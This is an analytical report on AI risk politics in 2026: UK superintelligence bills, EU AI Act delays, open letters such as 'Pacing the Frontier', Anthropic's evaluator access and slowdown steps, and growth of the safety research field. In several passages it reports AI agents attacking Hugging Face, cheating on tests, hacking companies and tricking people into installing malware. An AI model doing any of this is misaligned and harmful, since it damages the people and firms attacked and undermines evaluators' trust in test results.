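The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, and MPs from several parties proposed an amendment in March. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, the draft was meant to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict the systems that might lead to it, and make progress towards an international ban.

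Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government refused. It was instead exploring narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher speak briefly in favour of a new law but doesn't guarantee time to pass it. Such bills very rarely become law without the government's help.

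### What a signature is worth

A signature is weak evidence of political will, because signing carries little political risk. Viscount Camrose, for example, was the minister for AI in a Conservative government that decided against legislation, and he signed ControlAI's list after leaving office. The peers on the list never have to face voters. The 32 devolved politicians also took a public position, but they cannot vote on bills at Westminster.

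The September letter is better evidence, at least for its Labour signatories, who were asking their own prime minister for something his government had just rejected. A real test would come if party managers told those MPs to vote against a frontier AI bill, or if a minister who had signed gave up another bill to make room for one.

The signatures may still have been useful, because they show a nervous minister that support exists in every main party, and some signatories could become ministers. ControlAI also had a draft bill ready, which most public campaigns lack. If its method eventually works, that will only partly support the claim that public concern affects regulation, because the group approached officeholders directly and used public opinion mainly as a supporting argument.

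### An attack and a letter

The government's tone changed in the autumn. On 8 October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as struggling to agree how far the rules should go. Four days later Narayan, who now attended cabinet, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would consider strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including against loss of control, and would look at how to report near misses.

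On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always remain in control of AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The only bill he promised to pass was the cyber bill, which would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The announcement included no duty for frontier developers to submit their models for testing. The MPs' report in November had listed this kind of gap, along with the lack of any power to stop a dangerous release.

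Voters do not seem to have been the main reason Burnham changed his mind. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the Financial Times, which thought AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July. Another commentator credited a warning letter from AISI and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in which officials suspected the attackers had used AI. A focusing event and trusted experts apparently persuaded him after two years of polls had failed to. Public opinion may have helped indirectly, since Politico's reporter thought Downing Street felt it had to show it had the issue under control.

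Britain did act quickly on harms that people could easily picture. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister takes credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and for announcing a ban on social media for children under 16. Newsom similarly put deepfakes ahead of catastrophic risk in California in 2024.

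### Brussels started early

The European Union did things in the opposite order.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposed the AI Act, with no specific rules for general-purpose models |
| November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of such models |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the member governments agreed on the final terms |
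| August 2024 | The Act entered into force |
| August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models began to apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposed to delay other parts of the Act |
| July 2026 | The Omnibus, the law containing the delay, entered into force |

The original proposal for the EU's AI Act dealt mainly with uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. It grew out of several years of work by officials and expert groups, with no mass movement behind it. Some governments and campaigners were already arguing for rules on general-purpose models before ChatGPT, but its release made the lack of such rules obvious to many more people.

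The companies nearly kept those rules out. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for developers of the underlying models. Two promising young developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. The compromise put the heaviest duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

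Public concern after ChatGPT's release probably strengthened the EU's AI Act, but the circumstances were unusual because a bill was already halfway through the process and specialists knew it in detail. Legislators could add a chapter to it instead of starting from nothing, whereas Britain had no such bill in 2023.

Other interests drove the delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Trump administration was also attacking European technology rules. The Commission also had a practical argument, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. Consumer and civil rights groups opposed the delay.

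The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk uses were due to apply. High-risk uses such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. The delay went ahead even though about half of Europeans told Ipsos that year that AI products made them nervous.

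Europe continued to regulate frontier AI, as the Omnibus left the duties on the most powerful models in place. Legislators postponed technical requirements that were expensive for thousands of ordinary businesses. They also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, in response to a scandal over sexualised pictures made with xAI's chatbot Grok, which voters had seen in the news.

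### Elections, agendas and state laws

American politicians had a more urgent reason to take a position on AI than British or European ones, because they had to face voters in November 2026. The next general election in Britain need not be held until 2029, and the next European Parliament election is due that year. Britain changed its prime minister in the summer of 2026 without a general election. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that possible 2028 presidential candidates were rushing out plans on AI in September 2026, and that Maryland's governor had just published one.

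The Sanders bill and the Sobel bill, two weeks apart, both failed to win over the people who controlled the timetable. In Congress, that control can change every two years. Lieu's party will gain it in January, and Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Sobel has no such control even though he belongs to the governing party, because ministers decide how the Commons spends most of its time.

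Britain is a difficult case for the claim that public concern leads to regulation. In the United States, supporters of a bill can blame its failure on the filibuster or the president's veto. A British government with a large majority faces neither, and could probably pass a frontier AI law within a year if it wanted to. Widespread public concern was not enough to persuade the government to do so, even though its manifesto had promised the law.

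American campaigners also have more legislatures to lobby, because states can pass frontier AI laws when Congress does not. Scotland and Wales could hardly do the same, because Westminster controls product standards, internet services and national security. In the European Union, a single law covers all 27 countries and mostly prevents them from adding stricter rules. So when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, no member state could keep them in force on its own.

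## What open letters do, from 2015 to 2026

Since 2015, AI researchers, executives and celebrities have signed a series of open letters about AI risk, each with hundreds or thousands of signatures. The letters probably made AI risk a more respectable subject among researchers and helped to put it on governments' agendas in 2023. But there is little sign that they changed what the public believes, and no company has stopped building more powerful AI in response to one.

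### Six letters

The Future of Life Institute organised the letters of 2015, 2017, March 2023 and October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement of May 2023. The newest letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from employees of AI companies, with support from the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

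| Date | Demand | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial | Thousands, including Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk | About $7 million in grants for 37 research projects |
| January 2017 | Respect for 23 principles that came out of a conference at Asilomar, California | Thousands, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind | California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 without making them binding |
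| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 1,000 at first and over 30,000 later, including Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | No leading company announced such a pause |
| May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Britain announced an AI safety summit eight days later |
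| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 50,000, from Bengio to Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon | Legislators proposed bans in 2026, but none passed |
| July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research | 1,134 employees of AI companies at launch | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea |

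Signature totals keep growing after a letter appears. The October 2025 figure is an early count from the AI Safety Newsletter, and the July 2026 figure is the first-day count from The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

### Wide support for vague demands

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter, which would have restricted their own companies. Two months later, all three signed a one-sentence statement that made no specific request. *Pacing the Frontier* also makes a mild demand. It calls on the US government to help develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. It doesn't specify the tools or when to use them.

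The signatories also disagree with one another, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately slowing AI might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, described a "deadly race" and said companies must slow down together if humanity is to survive, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

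The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the statement ought to be uncontroversial, because people may one day need to slow AI and it would then be too late to prepare. A vague text that nearly everyone can accept is a good way to count the people who share a worry. But it leaves the remedy to whoever drafts the law, and Culpepper found that companies have the most influence at that stage.

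### Four effects to look for

People can learn from an open letter what prominent figures think. Political scientists call this kind of signal an elite cue. Most people can't judge whether AI might escape human control, so they may rely on a famous scientist's opinion. If letters work this way, people who hear about one should become more worried than similar people who don't, especially if they trust the signatories.

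A letter can also create the common knowledge that ControlAI sought among legislators. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of a company's 100 researchers privately want to slow down. Each would speak up if at least 30 colleagues agreed, but each thinks that only ten do, so all 60 keep quiet. A list of all 60 names would show them that enough colleagues agree, and they would speak up even though their views on AI had not changed. If many more people began to speak openly while private opinions stayed the same, that would be evidence of this effect.

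Within a profession, signatures can make a view respectable. A young researcher may avoid a subject that senior colleagues laugh at, but reconsider when she sees their names on a letter about it. If a letter has this effect, mainstream researchers, including some who never signed, will probably begin to publish and fund work on the subject.

Finally, a letter can put a demand on the political agenda. Evidence of this would be that officials quoted the letter or took up its specific demand, and that they were not moving in that direction before it appeared.

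### Little movement in the polls

Before the open letters of 2023, a majority of Americans were worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race. In Monmouth University polls, 44% were very or somewhat worried about this in 2015, and 55% were in January 2023, two months before the pause letter.

The best evidence that open letters from prominent people raised public concern comes from Pew Research Center polls. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and both of the 2023 letters appeared in those eight months. GPT-4 was also released in that period, and many people tried ChatGPT for the first time, so the polls can't separate the effect of reading about a letter from the effect of using a chatbot.

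The October 2025 letter did not coincide with any comparable rise. Pew's figure was 50% in June 2025 and 52% a year later. The share of voters who told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could get out of control was also about the same before the letter and a year after it. If the letter had a large effect on average belief, something else must have cancelled it, which is hard to believe in a year of serious accidents.

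Trust may be part of the reason. In the Engagious focus groups, warnings from the heads of AI companies failed to convince conservatives. Prominent people also send conflicting signals. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes another letter of July 2026 that defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic did not sign it. The Next Web notes that the other big AI companies had publicly supported openness only days before their employees asked for a way to slow AI down. A reader who saw both letters might have wondered what the industry wanted, because no government can easily withdraw a model once anyone can download it.

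### Researchers who already believed it

There is better evidence that letters revealed beliefs researchers already held. In 2022, Grace and her colleagues surveyed several hundred people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. A larger survey in autumn 2023 found the same median. Between the two surveys, hundreds of researchers publicly signed a statement about extinction. This is what we would expect if many people had been worried all along and only then said so openly. However, most of the researchers Grace contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest.

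John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. By the time Willison wrote about the statement, it had 1,324 signatories, 190 more than on its first day. Some of the later signatories may have waited to see who else would sign, but others may have heard about it late.

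The 2015 letter is the clearest example of an open letter making a view respectable. That year Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The letter called only for research that most computer scientists could support, and it did not predict a disaster. Its signatories included leading academics and people from the main AI companies. In 2016 Amodei, then at Google, and colleagues from Google, OpenAI and two universities published a list of practical safety problems.

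The letter was only partly responsible. It followed a conference in Puerto Rico where the Future of Life Institute brought together AI researchers and safety advocates, and within days of the letter's publication Musk promised the institute $10 million. Grants from that money gave researchers who might have ignored a list of signatories good reason to pay attention.

The Asilomar principles had wide support but no money or enforcement behind them. The organisers kept only principles supported by at least 90% of the conference participants who voted on them. One was that AI developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Nine years later, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees, said that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

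### Before the Bletchley summit

Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, is the official action that people most often credit to open letters. The order of events only partly supports this.

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. On 29 March the British government published a policy paper on AI that proposed no new laws. In late April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on powerful AI models. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. The extinction statement came out on 30 May, and Sunak announced the summit on 7 June.

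Sunak's government was therefore discussing extinction with three of the statement's signatories before the statement appeared. He probably did not start planning a summit from nothing in the eight days after its release. The statement may have made a summit easier to announce, because he could point to hundreds of experts instead of three executives with products to sell. The pause letter came before all of these steps, but GPT-4 did too, so the timing doesn't show that the letter caused them.

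Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also quoted the statement's sentence about extinction in her annual speech that September. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at Bletchley recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it did not mention a pause. The two letters of 2023 helped to get the subject discussed, though governments did not take up the only specific demand in either letter, which was for a pause.

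### A week after the attack

The timing of *Pacing the Frontier* raises the same problem. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported the two events together. The statement is about automated AI research, on which Anthropic had published its own work in June, and does not mention the attack. The attack probably brought the statement more readers.

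The statement can't have prompted the AI Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act, because their sponsors introduced both bills five days before it came out. In September, legislators who had sponsored state laws on frontier AI said the subject had become more urgent, citing reports of AI agents that had cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). These incidents seem to have influenced the legislators more than open letters did.

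The US government has done little of what the employees asked for. In September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a form of international cooperation on AI, but it deals with incidents after they happen and gives no one a way to slow research.

### What a signature costs

An employee who signs an open letter may anger the people who decide her pay, while a member of the public risks little by signing. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to let staff criticise them openly, and six of the 13 stayed anonymous. The Hill quotes their complaint that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing their concerns. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that spring and refused to promise not to criticise it. He expected this to cost him shares worth about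 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later said that it would not take such shares back.

*Pacing the Frontier* was much safer to sign. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Anthropic employees risked little by publicly agreeing with their chief executive, and some may have found it more awkward not to sign.

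Yet almost a quarter of the early signatories withheld their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the first day, shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Some of the anonymous signatories may have worked for companies that were less welcoming of the statement. Meta, for example, declined to comment on it even though its chief AI scientist had signed.

The public responded more strongly to a resignation, which is a greater personal sacrifice than signing a letter. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September brought PauseAI almost seven times as many volunteers in a week as it had been gaining each week after the attack on Hugging Face, when more than a thousand other AI workers published their statement. Coxon's warning was also far more alarming than theirs, so the sacrifice may not explain the whole difference.

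### Signing and building

Some signatories keep building the technology they warn about. Musk signed the pause letter the same month he registered his AI company, xAI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, and their companies went on to train much more powerful models.

This could be hypocrisy, but Grace's two-player game shows how an honest person might do both. With a 50% chance of disaster, each player wants to match the other but must guess what the other will do. Let *q* be the chance that the other holds back. On Grace's invented payoffs, holding back is worth −10(1 − *q*) and building is worth −*q* − 6(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is 0.8, so a player should hold back only if she is at least 80% sure her rival will do the same. An executive who puts the chance at 60% would keep building while sincerely wishing everyone would stop.

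An open letter could help in this situation by raising each side's estimate of *q*. But a rival can sign and carry on as before, so a signature should raise the estimate only a little. An inspector who can see whether the rival has slowed down would raise it much more.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* on the day it appeared, but their endorsements did not commit them to anything. OpenAI said the world would need to slow AI "at some point in the future". Anthropic welcomed the agreement that the world needs tools to slow AI.

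On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should already be slowing down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

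Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access, which would make the other agreements easier to check.

Amodei still did not support the 2023 pause letter. He wrote that pausing "made little sense back then" because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from models too weak to be dangerous. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But a pause could also have given governments time to prepare, and in July 2026 he signed a statement saying that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI.

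Altman agreed with the essay and said that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

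Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

### What Anthropic did

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic could require narrow cuts to what METR published but could not veto its findings, and METR could publicly object to the cuts.

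Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of employee-like access "has not entirely survived contact with reality", though he thinks the companies are right to let evaluators in. The evaluators still give outsiders far more information than a signature on an open letter does.

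On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed principles for a law and described steps Anthropic had taken without one. The details in the table come from Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

| Subject | What Amodei wants a law to require | What Anthropic did by itself |
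|---|---|---|
| Using a powerful new model to build its successor | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend | Set a wait of 14 days, which could grow |
| Slowing development | A power to block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |
| Outside evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Gave METR most of that access |

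The delay is the closest any of these companies came to the restraint the letters ask for, and it gave competitors time to catch up. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. But its six-week wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to impose, and far short of the "extra year or two" that he had hoped in September slowing down could give safety research. According to Diario TI, he presented the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

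It is hard to tell how much *Pacing the Frontier* influenced any of this. Amodei took the phrase in his title from it, and Schulman had urged companies in July to design ways of slowing down before the government got involved. But Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face and the speed of AI progress as his reasons, and he might have acted on those even without an open letter.

### Warnings as advertising

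A company that says its product could take over the internet is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for slowing the AI race, Anthropic was ahead in it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, whether or not Amodei and other leaders are sincere.

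Anthropic would probably avoid costly promises if its warnings were only advertising. Delaying a model is costly, and so are some of the laws that Amodei supports. He wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum standard, and he does not want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. These positions are the opposite of what a company would ask for if it only wanted one lenient national rule.

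A law that slowed every company equally could still benefit the leading one by making it harder for rivals to overtake it. Amodei also wants stricter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A company risks little by supporting a strict law until Congress is about to vote on one. What Anthropic's lobbyists ask for when the new Congress negotiates a bill in 2027 will be better evidence than the essays.

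Amodei agrees with Karpf that nobody should rely on technology companies to regulate themselves, but he rejects a pause or a ban as impossible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who has a bill with Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, replied to the November essay within hours: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

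## How awareness brings people into safety research

Technical safety research roughly doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, but it was already growing fast before ChatGPT made AI risk a subject of public debate. The field's training programmes now get far more applicants than they can take, so more public concern would probably add few researchers unless it also led governments or donors to fund more places.

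### Counting the field

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) worked on technical safety research and about 500 on non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100.

For the newer count, he listed organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an "intuitive guess" for each. The technical list has 50 FTEs at Britain's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. It also includes training programme staff, so not everyone on it does research.

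The list leaves out people who work on safety at organisations that do not focus on it, such as many university departments. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had all gone up since 2022, and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. McAleese replied that he had added organisations he previously missed. The count of technical FTEs fell from 620 in an early version of the post to 604 in a later one, after a reader spotted that one organisation appeared twice.

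Growth from 300 to 600 people in three years is about 26% a year (2<sup>1/3</sup> − 1). An undercount does not affect this rate if it missed the same share of people in both years. But if the 2022 estimate missed 100 people whom the 2025 list would have included, the field grew from 400 to 600, which is only 14% a year.

McAleese's curve, which he fitted to every year since 2010, gives growth of 21% a year. This is probably too low, because he counts each organisation as having its 2025 staff from the year it started. DeepMind's 30 safety researchers, for example, appear on his chart from 2010. A reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working in it, but the curve shows about 50. Growth over the next decade averaged 35% a year if the field started with 30 people, and 28% if it started with 50. McAleese recalls in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*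 that his 2022 model, which instead assumed each organisation began with one person and hired steadily, gave 28% a year.

For non-technical work, the two counts imply growth of 71% a year, which is hard to believe. The organisations on the 2025 list that already existed by the end of 2022 employ 294 FTEs, almost three times his estimate for the whole non-technical field that year. Some of these organisations have hired since then, but he probably missed others when he made his estimate.

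### Before and after ChatGPT

The founding dates in McAleese's lists give a rough idea of whether the field grew in response to public attention. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so nearly every organisation founded in 2022 or earlier predates it. The non-technical list totals 489, slightly below his headline figure.

| When the organisation started | Technical FTEs in 2025 | Non-technical FTEs in 2025 |
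|---|---|---|
| Before 2021 | 134 (22%) | 227 (46%) |
| 2021 or 2022 | 227 (38%) | 67 (14%) |
| January 2023 to September 2025 | 243 (40%) | 195 (40%) |

Technical organisations founded in 2021 and 2022 now employ about 113 FTEs per founding year, compared with 88 for those founded since. For non-technical organisations, the figure rose from about 33 to 71. Public attention after ChatGPT cannot explain the technical surge, which came first. It could explain much of the non-technical growth, which McAleese also sees speeding up around 2023. He also found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, though some may have added a fashionable label to work they were already doing.

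The table counts everyone under the year their employer was founded, so someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 after reading about the extinction statement counts under 2021. The newest organisations have also had less time to hire. The founding dates therefore show that the technical field did not need public attention to start growing quickly, but not how many people joined older organisations because of that attention.

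Official bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union account for 135 of the 438 FTEs at organisations that started in 2023 or later. If public attention helped to persuade British ministers to fund the AI Security Institute, it helped to create research posts without first persuading any researchers.

Research papers show a later and sharper rise. A language model classified every paper accepted at three leading AI conferences, using titles and abstracts. It labeled 1.0% as AI safety research in 2022, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure leaves out one conference that was still to come. Papers take months to write and review, so the jump in 2024 fits decisions that researchers made after ChatGPT's release and the open letters of 2023. But ChatGPT and its rivals also gave researchers something new to study, and computer scientists who had never worried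 about extinction could now write papers on how to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice.

Most of these papers came from outside the field that McAleese counted. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers that could be checked had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. The FTE figures therefore probably miss much of the growth since 2023. However, the paper count is a generous measure, because it gives a narrow study of chatbot security the same weight as one on loss of control.

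By spring 2026, nobody had published a reliable headcount for that year. In March, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that, on a rough estimate, the people at AI companies who focus on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people at most. McAleese's list has 90 full-time-equivalent technical staff at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta.

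### Books, friends and student groups

Many established safety researchers came from small communities where people often discussed AI risk long before it reached the news. Everyone interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* knew about effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, or about the online rationalist community. Most were active in at least one. Three said that *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, had strongly influenced their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of 80,000 Hours.

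In 2020, Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, surveyed about 200 people, most of whom worked on or were interested in improving the long-term future. About 2% mentioned podcasts as their introduction to effective altruism or related ideas, compared with about 7% in a broader survey of the movement that year. Open Philanthropy mostly invited people it or its advisers already knew, so the survey would have missed people who had entered by another route and stayed outside its network.

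Popular media can still reach future recruits. In 2020, many more people than before first heard of effective altruism on a podcast, mainly because of Sam Harris's. But joining that movement is several steps away from doing safety research. Most of this evidence also concerns people who got involved before ChatGPT was released, and none of it would include a student who changed her degree after reading about the Hugging Face attack in 2026.

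The evidence supports a narrow version of the claim that awareness brings people into safety research, in which a small number of able people hear a detailed argument from someone they trust. Reaching the few people who could do the work matters more than reaching the whole population. For illustration, if a campaign convinced a million adults, of whom one in 1,000 had the right skills and 1% of those changed careers, it would gain ten researchers. A lecturer who spoke to 200 PhD students in machine learning would gain as many if 5% of them changed direction. MATS, the field's best-known research fellowship, has directed some of its advertising at student groups for AI safety.

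Experts who agree that AI risk deserves concern may still take little interest in it. Of the AI experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Telling experts only that AI is dangerous would repeat what most of them already accept, while a seminar on the technical problem might give some of them a reason to work on it.

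Mass concern could still help the seminar bring students into safety research. A student may find it easier to tell her parents or supervisor that she plans to work on AI safety if they have read about it in the newspaper. The open letters had a similar effect among academics, making the subject more respectable. No survey has measured how often this determines whether someone enters the field.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

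MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months in Berkeley or London. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, before ChatGPT, and 4.3% in summer 2025. Interest rose with public attention. But applications to anything connected with AI probably rose in those years, as salaries did, and a fellowship that leads to jobs at Anthropic or OpenAI would attract ambitious programmers who had no fear of AI. Comparing MATS with an ordinary machine-learning fellowship would help separate concern about AI from career ambition.

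The table uses figures from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* to follow the summer 2026 applicants. An AI system did the first screening and scored the applications that passed. Mentors then reviewed those that remained.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
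| Ranked by at least one mentor or group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 applicants whom mentors ranked went onto a waiting list. MATS could have increased its places by half without asking mentors to take anyone they didn't want. It has since moved to three fellowships a year to make more room (MATS, 2026).

Most people who get into AI safety fellowships stay in the field. According to MATS, 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and 10% co-founded start-ups in those areas. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 current fellows and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and also found that about 80% of alumni were still in AI safety. He warns that he made this estimate quickly and without formally defining what counts as working in the field. His data also cover only people who mention their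 fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field may be less likely to do so.

Introductory courses reach more people, but there is less evidence about their results. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, is one of the main providers. In an early survey about its AI safety course, the vast majority of 61 respondents said they would look for a job, an internship or a fellowship next. The survey recorded plans rather than outcomes, and many of those who followed through will have faced the acceptance rates given above.

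None of these figures shows how many people would have become safety researchers anyway. Clay calls this the question he most wants to answer. A fellowship that takes 6% of its applicants chooses people with many other options, and some would have found a safety job without it. The effect of public awareness, which comes before people apply, is uncertain for the same reason, since the most suitable recruits may be the most likely to find the subject by themselves.

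### When applications double and places don't

If a wave of public concern doubled applications to MATS but the number of places stayed the same, there would be 4,406 applications for 126 places, and the acceptance rate would fall from 5.7% to 2.9%. The number of trainees would not rise, but their quality could, depending on how well MATS can tell strong applicants from weak ones.

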